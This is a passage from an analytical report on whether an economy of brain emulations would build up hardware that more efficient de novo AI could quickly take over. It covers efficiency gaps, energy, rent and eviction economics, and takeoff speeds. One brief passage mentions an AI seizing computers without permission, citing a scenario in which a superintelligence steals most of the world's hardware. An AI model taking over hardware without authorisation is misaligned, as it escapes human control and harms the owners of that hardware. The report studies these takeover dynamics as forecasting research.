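These upper figures deserve little weight. Sandberg is unsure how plausible they are, and some of his hardware scenarios exceed physical limits he cites in the same paper. In the top 5 per cent of these scenarios, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10^52 instructions a second. A kilogram of matter using one atom per bit could perform about 10^40 a second, so the dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of it.

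The order of arrival also depends on the data and the curve fitted to it. With an older set of figures on computing, hardware comes last in only 32 per cent of scenarios and neuroscience in 51 per cent. If Sandberg fits an exponential curve instead of an S-shaped one, hardware improves more slowly and nearly always comes last, and the median arrival date moves to 2115. He says that these alternatives don't change his conclusions drastically, but they greatly change how likely it is that cheap hardware will already exist when the first emulation arrives.

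More recent work doesn't settle whether hardware or neuroscience will come last either. Sandberg left memory out of the model because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing power was. The sums above suggest that memory is the scarcer of the two on today's machines, which makes it more likely that hardware comes last. But Schons thinks the main obstacle is biological data, and his optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If memory keeps improving at the pace of the supercomputers, the 200-fold gain would come by about 2043. On balance, the neuroscience will probably come last, at least if the less demanding levels of detail are good enough. The first emulated professionals might then pay for themselves almost immediately.

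This would make the first transition more abrupt, but it supports the first premise less than one might expect. De novo AI could use hardware built before emulations existed whether or not emulations ever arrived, so that hardware adds to the overhang without being a consequence of emulation. The premise depends on how much hardware people build after emulations arrive.

### Ten doublings

Hanson has tried to estimate how long an emulation economy would last before de novo AI overtook it. He estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. At the present rate of one doubling every 15 years, the economy would double 20 times in three centuries. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. An economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months.

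The calculation assumes that progress in AI keeps pace with innovation in the rest of the economy. Hanson argues that emulated researchers would speed up most fields together, and that adding researchers to one field brings diminishing returns. He expects a typical emulation to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so the ten-month era would last at least a thousand years for the emulations.

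On Hanson's assumptions, emulations bring economic growth forward but don make the economy any larger when de novo AI arrives. With emulations, the economy doubles ten times before then, which multiplies it by 2^10, or 1,024. If hardware kept pace, an emulation economy that started with a billion chips would have about a trillion when AI arrived. A world without emulations also needs ten more doublings to reach AI, so its economy grows 1,024-fold too, although this takes 150 years. The trillion chips therefore don't support the first premise, which compares the stock of hardware with what the world would otherwise have had *when de novo AI arrived*.

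The emulation economy would still have more hardware, because it would spend a larger share of its output on computers. Suppose a world without emulations spends 1 per cent of its output on computing. An emulation economy might spend half of its output, since computers would have replaced its workers. It would then build about 50 times as much hardware from the same output.

The advantage could be much larger if growth came from copying as well as from new ideas. Hanson suggests that half of the emulation economy's growth might come from making more emulations. In that case, the economy would double twice for each step of innovation, so it would double 20 times before AI arrived instead of ten. The ten extra doublings would make its size advantage over a world without emulations, at the same stage of AI research, another thousand times larger.

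However, Hanson made his estimate before today's language models, and few people who follow AI would now say that it is more than a century from human level. If emulations arrived during a long halt to AI development, most of the work on AI might already be finished, and the rest might take two doublings of the economy rather than ten. Hardware would then grow only fourfold before de novo AI arrived, although the larger share of spending on computers would still add to that if there were time.

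### Energy, heat and factories

An economy that doubles every month has to keep building things. Sandberg cites an official American forecast from 2013 in which the world's electricity production nearly doubles between 2010 and 2040, whereas the economy in Hanson's illustration doubles ten times in ten months. Most of the emulations in Sandberg's model use far more energy than a biological brain, and in some cases a single one needs more electricity than the whole world produced at the time. He expects energy costs to matter most for early emulations if hardware is the last required technology to arrive. If the neuroscience takes decades longer, computers may be efficient enough by then to run an emulation on very little power.

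How far efficiency can improve depends on the emulation's level of detail. Ordinary computing erases information, and Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. If each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, an emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s could in theory run on about three watts, while one that needs 10^25 FLOP/s would use at least 30 megawatts on any ordinary computer. Today's chips use millions of times more energy than this theoretical minimum. Sandberg finds that many of his efficiency trends approach the limit after 2050. Progress would then either slow down or require reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. Extreme cooling doesn't help much, because the cooling itself takes energy.

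All of this energy ends up as heat. Suppose that emulations begin by using 1 per cent of today's electricity and efficiency stays the same. After the hardware doubles ten times, they use ten times as much electricity as the whole world does now. Spread over the Earth's surface, the heat comes to 0.07 watts per square metre, which the planet could tolerate. After 20 doublings it is about 70 watts per square metre, compared with about four trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A millionfold increase in hardware would therefore require much more efficient chips or putting hardware somewhere other than Earth.

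Factories would probably slow growth before heat did. An advanced chip takes around three months to make, and a new chip factory usually takes at least two years to build. In an economy that doubled monthly, demand would be eight times as high by the time today's silicon wafers became finished chips. Hanson argues that firms can often get around physical delays by spending more. A chipmaker could build many factories at once, and emulated engineers could plan them quickly, but each wafer would still need hundreds of coating, etching and cleaning steps, one after another. Doubling every year or two seems easier to defend than doubling every month, though it would still be very fast for heavy industry.

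Slower hardware growth would not change the size of the overhang if AI research slowed by the same factor. Ten doublings produce the same thousandfold increase whether they take ten months or ten years. But the need to build factories and power stations may slow hardware growth more than it slows research. Suppose the number of chips doubles once a year and fast emulated researchers work out how to build de novo AI in six months. The stock of chips would grow by only about 40 per cent in that time. The first premise is therefore strongest if AI research needs a lot of new hardware, for example to train large models, because the researchers would then have to wait for the factories too.

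## Whether de novo AI could take over the emulations' hardware

However much hardware an emulation economy builds, the argument also depends on its second and third premises, that de novo AI can do far more with the same machines and that it takes them over quickly. The second is mostly a matter of engineering, but the third also depends on who owns the machines and what the owners are legally allowed to do.

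### How much computing a brain's work takes

An emulation may use much of its computing to simulate biological detail that makes no difference to its work. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks without that detail. He consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods. One added up the arithmetic needed to model neurons and synapses in just enough detail to do those tasks. Another started from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaled up. He also used the brain's energy supply and the physics of heat to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and thought there was less than a 10 per cent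 chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

An emulation that skips idle synapses needs roughly 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, so the efficiency gap is a factor of about 300 to 1,000. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the gap could be as small as 3 or as large as 100,000. More detailed emulations would widen it. One that needed 10^22 FLOP/s would use ten million times Carlsmith's central figure, but Grace (2015) estimated that running it would cost about $1 billion an hour, so nobody would hire it until hardware became vastly cheaper.

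The number of minds a given stock of hardware can run depends heavily on how much compute each mind needs. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, started from a world stock of at least 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. All the computers on Earth would have run about 200 minds if each needed 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the brain estimates she collected, or 200,000 if each needed Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

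Carlsmith's figure is weaker evidence than it looks that de novo AI would need less computing than emulations. The method he trusts most estimates how much computing it takes to model the brain's own mechanisms, and a program that did this would be close to a very stripped-down emulation. If 10^15 is right, emulations might eventually run on that much computing too. De novo AI might need even less, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's, but Carlsmith doesn't estimate that minimum. He also leaves out memory, which is the main reason an emulation needs 20,000 chips.

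### Counting work instead of copies

A leading language model today occupies perhaps 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could hold 1,250 to 2,500 copies of it. If later models needed 100 chips each, only 200 would fit.

But one instance may do much less or much more than one worker. If a model can't run a court case, a thousand instances of it can't replace a lawyer. On the other hand, one instance might serve dozens of users at once. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and it can apply them to dozens of conversations in a single reading.

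A better measure is how much hardware an hour of finished work takes. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough estimate for one company. It started from about 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using to run its models, which produced some 19 trillion tokens a day. It then estimated in two ways how many tokens are equal to a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, so a full day's work might take 0.8 to 8 million. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI arrived at about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

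Each of these workers works eight hours a day on chips that run for 24, so an hour of work takes about 0.2 chip-hours. An emulation running at human speed takes 20,000 chip-hours, about 100,000 times as many. At the two ends of the interval, the ratio would be roughly 6,000 and 4 million. When Epoch AI instead divided the same hardware by Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, it got only about 100,000 workers, or five chips each, and a ratio of around 4,000.

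Prices provide a rough check. At $10 per million tokens, an hour-long task costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5. If a chip-hour costs $2, that would pay for 0.5 to 5 chip-hours. The actual hardware use is probably lower, because 480,000 chips at $2 an hour come to $23 million a day, or about $1.20 per million tokens. Newer models don't seem to change the estimate much, since eight hours of an analyst's work with Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, costs very roughly $7 to $30, or $1 to $4 an hour. Milkweed makes a similar calculation from prices in the newsletter essay *Compute as People* and gets half an H100-hour per hour of expert labour, again only for tasks that current models can do.

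| Basis of the estimate | Chip-hours per hour of work | Gap against a 20,000-chip emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s at an H100's ordinary speed | 15 | 1,300 |
| One instance per worker | 8–16 | 1,250–2,500 |
| Epoch AI, from brain FLOP/s | 5 | 4,000 |
| Milkweed, from prices | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | 0.2 | 100,000 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the gap, because the tasks AI can do today are likely to be the ones that take it little compute. An AI that could do everything an emulation can might need to think much longer about the hard parts. If it used 100 times as many tokens per hour of work, the gap in the last row would fall to 1,000. A gap of 1,000 to 10,000 seems a reasonable guess for an emulation that needs 20,000 chips.

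### Leaner and distilled emulations

Hardly anyone would employ a 20,000-chip emulation at today's price of $40,000 an hour, so the emulations that eventually fill data centres may need much less computing power. In a 2008 blog exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson predicted that developers would cut corners and quickly find "several orders of magnitude" of easy efficiency gains, after which further gains would soon become hard to find.

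A hundredfold saving would reduce an emulation to 200 chips, enough for only about 12 to 25 instances of a leading model, compared with 1,250 to 2,500 before. A thousandfold saving would leave 20 chips, enough for one or two instances. AI would still be 100 times as efficient as the 20-chip emulation on the token-based estimate, but only four times as efficient on the estimate from brain FLOP/s.

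One way to save a lot of computation is distillation, in which engineers train a small neural network to imitate a larger system, in this case the emulation. How well this works probably depends on the training data available. If the network can learn from the signals passing between brain regions, each second of emulated life provides about 86 billion neuron firings, even at one per neuron. If it can learn only from what the emulation says, it gets two or three words per second, so training could take an enormous amount of emulated time.

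Imitating what a person will do in the next few seconds is probably much easier than imitating how their memories and opinions change over a year, because the training data for those changes might have to include many such years. An emulation would have to live through them, and might reasonably refuse. How much this matters depends on the job. Hanson's two-hour plumber hardly needs to change at all, whereas a lawyer has to remember a case for months.

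Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, a distilled copy that matches only a person's outputs is a simulation rather than an emulation, though an employer might not care about the difference. Such a copy would be an ordinary neural network, so it could run on the same hardware as de novo AI and use much the same efficiency tricks. Distilling emulations would therefore narrow the gap between them and de novo AI.

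Trimming the emulations probably wouldn't close the gap entirely. Brains evolved under tight limits on chemistry and energy, and a good part of any brain runs a body that an emulated accountant doesn't have. A faithful copy of a person's thinking is likely to keep some of this waste, while the designers of de novo AI have no reason to. Emulations in the previous section's three imagined economies used 20,000, 1,400 and 100 chips. If a de novo AI needs half a chip rather than the ten assumed there, the emulations use 40,000, 2,800 and 200 times as much hardware. De novo AI would thus still need less hardware after quite a lot of trimming, although the ratio at the time of the second transition could easily be in the tens or hundreds.

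### Running AI on the emulations' chips

Emulations and language models both need plenty of fast memory. The 1.6 petabytes in 20,000 H100s could hold 800 copies of a model with two terabytes of weights. But emulations and language models do quite different arithmetic. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and AI chips have special circuits for this, called matrix units. With them, an H100 can do nearly 10^15 operations a second at reduced precision, about 15 times its ordinary rate.

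Brain simulations normally leave the matrix units idle. When a neuron fires, the computer makes a small, separate update to each of thousands of synapses scattered through memory, whereas matrix units are designed to process regular tables of numbers. Emulations running on H100s would therefore leave most of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused, even in a full data centre. AI could use that capacity as soon as somebody installed it on the chips.

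*CerebroSim* (2026), a simulator that models brain-sized networks on the LineShine supercomputer, uses matrix hardware to help generate random numbers. The wiring of these networks is random within statistical rules, so the program can recreate each synapse from the same random seed whenever a signal is due. This saves a great deal of memory because the synapses don't have to be stored. Carlsmith mentions an earlier simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who also had to regenerate its wiring because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes to store it. Regenerating the wiring would not work for an emulation of a particular person, because her memories depend on details that no random seed would reproduce. *CerebroSim*'s method also requires synapses that never change.

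Owners of emulations might choose chips without matrix units. *Constructive community race* (2025) reviews work on a model of a small patch of cortex that laboratories use as a standard for comparing simulators. In one study it covers, a gaming card, the RTX 4090, ran the model faster than the V100 and A100 data-centre chips. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the gaming card was newer, but it suggests that the best chip for AI may not be the best buy for an emulation.

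AI could still run on chips without matrix units, though less efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs at most 600 billion operations per token. Without using their matrix units, eight H100s could then produce up to 900 tokens a second. If an hour-long task takes 100,000 to a million tokens, finishing it in an hour requires 28 to 280 tokens a second, so the eight chips could do the work of 3 to 32 people. Real systems run well below peak speed. At a tenth of it, each AI worker would need 2.5 to 25 chips, and an emulation that needs 20,000 chips would still use 800 to 8,000 times as many.

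The loss would also vary with the task. A model first reads its instructions and any documents (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decoding). Prefill handles many tokens together and needs a lot of arithmetic. Decoding with long documents is usually limited by memory speed instead, so chips chosen for fast memory might do it well even without matrix units. Because the two stages use hardware so differently, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models them separately when estimating how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

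### Training a new AI on them

Training would suffer much more. In an example Carlsmith cites, an image-recognition program used about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and 10^19 in training, a billion times as many.

Training a language model at the top of Epoch AI's size range for GPT-5 on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the 20,000 chips running one emulation could finish in ten weeks if they had matrix units, but would need nearly three years without them.

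A developer could rent the chips of 15 emulations to make up the difference, but would then have to connect them. The chips that run a single emulation exchange signals about every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so they need very fast links. Separate emulations can talk to each other over an ordinary internet connection. A data centre built as cheaply as possible might therefore contain many tightly connected groups of chips with only slow links between them. Each group would have 20,000 chips, or only 100 if emulations had come to need that few. Either size would be enough to run an AI that needs 8 or 16 chips. A big training run would be harder, because it has to move large amounts of data among all its chips.

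The emulations' hardware would probably be much more useful for running AI than for training it. A trained model could spread quickly across the existing machines, but developers might first have to build a specialised training centre, which would take time.

### If emulations run on brain-like chips

Hardware specialised for emulations could still suit AI. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes brain simulations run on commercial chips that have a large amount of memory spread among their processing cores. Each core updates its own neurons and records which of them fired, and the system packs the results into short lists before passing them on. This is meant to reduce the time that processors spend waiting for memory and messages. Companies already sell chips with this general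 design for AI, so a stock of them could be switched from emulations to AI fairly easily.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the brain's neurons, would be harder to repurpose for AI. The more closely the circuits follow one neuron equation, the worse they would be at anything else. The efficiency gap therefore has to reflect how much of the emulations' own hardware AI would need. If the gap on H100s were 2,000 but AI ran only a twentieth as efficiently on the neuromorphic chips, the effective gap would be 100.

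The first emulations will probably use programmable chips, because nobody yet knows which biological details matter. Researchers still testing different equations for neurons and synapses would not want chips built to run only one set. Brain simulation has been moving toward programmable hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a shift from specialised supercomputers to graphics processors, and *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) extends the approach to large clusters. Some simulation software, such as the GeNN program described in *Constructive community race*, also lets researchers write their own equations.

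This would change once emulations worked well and firms employed millions of them. A chip designer could then save money and electricity by building the successful equation into the circuits. An emulation economy would have more hardware the longer it lasted, but that hardware might also become less suitable for anything except emulations.

AI researchers would also adapt their designs to whatever hardware was cheap. Modern neural networks first became practical on graphics chips designed for video games. In an economy with billions of brain-like chips, emulated researchers would have strong reason to look for an AI design that suited those chips. The search might delay de novo AI, but if it succeeded, the new AI would run well on the existing hardware.

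### Who can pay the rent

In November 2008 Carl Shulman wrote a guest post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, for the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. He assumed Hanson's economy, where wages barely cover the rent on hardware. An emulation without savings therefore could not raise its bid for hardware.

Suppose an investor pays to train one emulation slightly better than the rest. Its copies earn slightly more on the same hardware, so they can offer more rent. The hardware's owner accepts, and the emulations already running there have to leave. Shulman imagined a Google data centre containing millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can see that Google will soon evict them, and they will die because they have no other computer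 to run on. Shulman developed the point in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), arguing that even a modest advantage could let one lineage of emulations outbid the others.

Both of Shulman's bidders were emulations. De novo AI that was far more efficient than emulations would be a much stronger competitor. Suppose a rack of computers rents for $200 an hour and runs one emulation that earns the same amount. If a new AI could do the work of 100 emulations on that rack, it would earn $20,000 an hour at the old price of labour. Its owner could offer the landlord $400 an hour, twice the current rent, and keep $19,600.

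As more AIs start work, the price of labour falls, perhaps to $10 an hour. The AI on the rack now earns $1,000, which is still five times the original rent, while an emulation earns $10. At any price of labour, the AI can bid up to 100 times as much for the rack as the emulation can, if both can do the same jobs. If customers insist on an emulation for some jobs, as they might for a trusted family doctor, the emulations doing those jobs could keep their wages and their racks.

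Landlords would also switch tenants faster if the productivity gap were wider. Suppose changing tenants leaves a rack empty for a week and loses the landlord $33,600 in rent. A new emulation that is 10 per cent more productive can add at most $20 an hour to the rent, so the landlord needs at least ten weeks to recover the loss. An AI that does the work of 100 emulations could cover it with less than two hours' earnings at the old price of labour. Small improvements among emulations might therefore spread slowly, but landlords would want to switch to such an AI immediately.

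### What would slow the change

Long leases would slow the change less than one might expect. A firm with a ten-year lease on a data centre can replace its own emulations with AI, or sublet the machines to someone who will. The lease affects who gets the extra money, but AI ends up running on the hardware either way. A lease would protect an emulation only if she held it herself and preferred staying alive to making a profit.

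Emulations that own their hardware are better protected, and Shulman makes an exception for emulations with capital. An owner can refuse every bid, but while labour still costs $200 an hour, her rack could earn her up to $20,000 an hour by running AI. She could save her state, pause for a day without noticing, and wake up with several hundred thousand dollars. Many owners would probably do this at least part of the time. Those who kept working might no longer be able to live on their wages. An emulation that uses $28 of electricity an hour loses money once the price of labour has fallen to $10 an hour, even if it pays no rent.

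Governments could give running minds a legal right not to be switched off early. How much hardware this protected would depend on how long copies normally live. In Hanson's example of the plumber, nearly all the copies end after two hours. The law would protect little of their hardware, because the owner could wait until evening and install AI instead of the next day's copies. To keep emulations on the hardware, the law would have to reserve it for them or limit how much AI could rent.

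Shulman argued that one country would find it hard to keep such rules alone. If a rival allowed the more productive minds, it might quickly gain an economic and military lead, and other countries might drop their rules to keep up. This is a serious problem for national laws, but less so for a treaty. If emulations came first because of a long worldwide halt to AI, governments would already have some means of enforcing limits on computing. If those means still worked, governments could use them to control the changeover.

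Shulman thought emulations facing eviction could also turn to politics or violence, and find allies among others who expected to be evicted next. Hanson, in a reply that he and Yudkowsky also reprinted, said that people in poor societies had often accepted early death and extreme inequality without revolt. He suggested that landlords could fit devices to shut down hardware due for repossession, introduce better workers slowly, and avoid putting many copies in the same place if they would become obsolete together. They could also train each clan in several trades so that some of its members would survive any change. Where emulations were free to refuse a contract, landlords might have to promise them retirement at a slow speed that was cheap to run.

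Most of these measures depend on only some emulations becoming obsolete at a time. De novo AI that could do every job would threaten all of them at once, including the police officers and soldiers a landlord would call for help. Training a clan in several trades would not help if AI were better at each one. Shulman expected successful clans to consist of copies willing to die for the clan, but such sacrifice makes sense mainly because other members survive. Copies would have less reason to make way for an AI that replaced the whole clan, unless the clan owned it.

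Retiring emulations might help keep the peace, since it would cost little compared with the hardware it freed. About 100 large hard disks could store the two petabytes that describe an emulation's synapses, for a few tens of thousands of dollars, whereas 20,000 H100s cost $600 million. But reading all the disks takes around 22 hours, and the computer would have to do this at least once for every second the emulation experienced. One subjective hour would take at least nine years. Some evicted emulations might accept this as survival, but others surely would not.

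An AI might also take over computers without permission. Grace begins her calculation with a scenario in which a superintelligence steals most of the world's hardware.

How fast a takeover must be to matter depends on how quickly ordinary growth supplies new hardware. Suppose a law reserved all existing chips for emulations and gave AI all the new ones. If the stock doubled every month, AI would have as many chips as the emulations after a month, without evicting any of them. If it doubled every two years, the law would delay AI by two years, and evicting the emulations within a few months would make a large difference.

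In a lightly regulated economy with a gap of 100 or more, most rented hardware could probably switch to running de novo AI within months. If emulations owned most of the machines, or had enough votes to reserve them, the share that switched might stay small for years. Even a small share could matter, because with a gap of 1,000, AI on just 1 per cent of the chips would do ten times as much work as all the emulations had done before.

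## Whether AI would arrive in one step or by degrees

The fourth premise is that de novo AI arrives in one step. A sudden arrival could mean that machine work rises by a large factor, that the rise happens within weeks, or that people have no time to react. Any of these can happen without the others.

### The size of the step

If all the emulations' hardware changes use, machine work rises by the full efficiency gap, e/a. Suppose instead that owners switch only a share s of the C chips. The remaining emulations do the work of (1 − s) × C/e people and the AIs do the work of s × C/a. Dividing this total by the original C/e, and writing g for the efficiency gap, gives

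step at arrival = 1 + s(g − 1)

This is a rough model made for this report and doesn't come from the literature. Some values:

| Efficiency gap | 1% of chips switch | 10% switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 101 | 1,000 |

A law limiting AI to a tenth of the hardware would keep the rise to about threefold if engineers had already made emulations efficient, but would allow a hundredfold rise if they hadn't.

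The size of the stock cancels out here too, so the very large stock in the first premise doesn't affect the relative size of the jump. It does determine how many new AIs there are, which affects what they can do next.

### Calendar time and subjective time

A wide gap can make even a slow changeover look sudden. Suppose owners switch 10 per cent of the original chips each year, at a steady rate. With a gap of 1,000, machine work doubles once 0.1 per cent of the chips have switched, which takes less than four days. With a gap of 20, it doubles after about six months, when about 5 per cent have switched.

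How long this feels depends on how fast a mind runs. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a week as 19 years. Emulated officials at that speed could hold a long inquiry within the week, if they could afford the hardware. A retired emulation running at a hundredth of human speed would experience four weeks as under seven hours. Biological people get no extra time, and new buildings and chip shipments still take as long for everyone.

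Fast emulations also lose much of their advantage if the new AI runs just as fast, because the AI could act throughout the 19 subjective years they would have to discuss it.

### AI that can do only part of the work

The step formula assumes that AI can do every job an emulation does. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes an AI's efficiency, the work it does per unit of computing, from its capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. His model of AI research assumes that tasks depend on one another, so an enormous supply of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. He suggests that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

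In this model there is a limit to what AI can add while it still needs others to do part of the work:

maximum output = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the labour of people doing the tasks AI can't, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most sixfold, even with unlimited hardware.

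Emulations could take the place of the human researchers in his equations. It is a stretch to apply a model of AI research to a whole economy, but it gives some idea of how much the missing tasks matter. With a gap of 1,000 and a tenth of the chips running AI, the results are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Total output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 5 times |
| 90% | 66 times |
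| 99% or more | 101 times |

If the first AI worth running could already do everything, output would rise a hundredfold as fast as owners could install it. If AI took over tasks gradually over some years, output would reach the same level without a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. On that schedule, most of the rise would come late, because going from half the tasks to nearly all of them adds far more output than reaching half. Davidson's forecast is a few years old and assumes no emulations.

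### Why AI might arrive by degrees

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known argument for a gradual arrival. He reasons that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first, and that version would already change the world a great deal.

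In an emulation economy, the slightly worse AI would first take the jobs it could do more cheaply than an emulation. Suppose AI can use half the hardware, and its efficiency relative to an emulation's starts at 1 and doubles each year. All the hardware together then does 1.5 times as much work as before after one year, 2.5 times after two and about 500 times after ten. The amount of work never quite doubles in any one year. Owners will have been installing AI for a decade by the time it is a thousand times as efficient as an emulation.

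Other kinds of mind might come between emulations and de novo AI. Engineers could trim emulations or distil them into smaller networks. Once they understood the parts of a brain well enough, they could also model only the parts a job requires. *Superintelligence 27*, summarizing Bostrom, notes that attempts at emulation may also produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a particular person's brain. If trimming, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI each cut the hardware per worker tenfold, the thousandfold gap would close in three stages, possibly years apart. Owners might be wary of the earlier stages because, according to the same summary, people know less about how a modified emulation would behave than an unmodified one.

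Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, proposes calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. An economy of emulations that doubled every month would have passed or failed this test before de novo AI arrived, so the test has to be rescaled. Today's economy doubles in about 15 years, so for one that doubles in a month, the four years become eight days and the one year becomes two days. An elevenfold rise in machine work in a week is three and a half doublings, or one every two days. If output rose as fast, it would fail the rescaled test unless it had already doubled over an eight-day period.

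Even in the ordinary case, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### How often technologies jump

One way to judge Christiano's argument is to look at other inventions. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected technologies that people suspected had advanced in a sudden jump and found measurements of their progress over time. It then calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new record was. If a record of 600 had been rising by two a year and somebody reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation noted every jump of at least ten years and called those of 100 years or more large. It called a jump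 robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump. This share is more like an upper limit than an average, because the researchers had gone looking for jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, of which about four, at a guess, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

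Even these figures include jumps at any point in a technology's history, but the fourth premise holds only if a jump comes just as AI becomes able to replace emulations. A more useful figure is the share of progress that came from large, robust jumps, which was about 14 per cent in an average trend. That suggests odds of perhaps one in seven that any particular stretch of progress would come from such a jump, and again the researchers had chosen trends that looked likely to jump.

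The type of measurement matters too. Most of the large jumps were in features such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, and AI Impacts found none in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. The two AI trends were also smooth. Ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its rivals' trend. The amount of work an AI does per chip seems closer to these measures of performance than to the height of a building, so the efficiency gap will probably widen fairly steadily.

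### Thresholds

Smooth progress on one measure can cause a jump in another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record, because none could fly far enough. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

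AI could be in a similar position. Suppose a job has 100 stages and fails if any stage goes wrong. An AI that gets each stage right 99 per cent of the time completes 37 per cent of jobs. At 99.9 per cent, it completes 90 per cent. An employer with reliable emulations might want only the second AI. By the time AI became employable, its efficiency on single stages could have been improving for years, so the gap might be 1,000 instead of the 1 assumed in the gradual example. Today's language models seem to fit this pattern, because on the tasks they can do they already need far less hardware than a 20,000-chip emulation would.

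Employers can make the threshold less sharp by dividing work between AI and emulations. An AI could do the 90 stages it was good at and leave the other ten to an emulation, who could also check the AI's results. On the figures in the table above, an AI that can do 90 per cent of tasks already provides about two thirds of the full increase in output. Few jobs are as sensitive to errors as the one with 100 stages, and people already use unreliable AI and correct its mistakes.

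There can also be warning before a threshold is crossed. Grace argues that anyone who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted the intercontinental missile, which cut the time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Landlords in an emulation economy could measure error rates in the same way, and would have good reason to.

### A missing insight

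AI might also arrive suddenly if researchers find one missing idea. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) records a disagreement about how likely this is. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that a few more advances, each about as important as deep learning, might solve most of the remaining problems. They thought these advances would more plausibly make an AI good at learning than directly make it good at everything.

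Hanson replied that the brain probably has many modules with different structures, and that one task may use several of them. The more parts a system has, the less anyone gains by improving one. He expected AI to improve like other complicated software, through many small changes. He pointed out that Google's software had given it an advantage in its own industry but very little elsewhere.

Progress in language models has since given some support to each side. A few general methods worked across law, programming and chemistry, which looks closer to the funder's view than to Hanson's. But those methods produced better models gradually over several years, so progress can be gradual even when it comes from a few powerful ideas.

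If emulation came first without any halt to AI, a missing insight would be more likely than it seems today, because researchers would have spent decades failing to build human-level AI, presumably for lack of something important. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* likewise argues that AI is more likely to arrive continuously if it arrives soon than if it takes a long time. Shulman and Sandberg reached a similar conclusion from the growth of hardware. Emulated researchers might find the missing insight by studying emulations, since they could pause a working brain and measure any cell.

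If governments had halted AI, it could advance in one step when the halt ended, even without a new insight. Researchers might already know of several ways to make AI more efficient but be forbidden to try them on a large scale, and they could then put these into use together. The step would probably be smaller than it sounds, because researchers who can't run large experiments don't know which of their ideas work.

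### Whether cheap emulations would keep weak AI out

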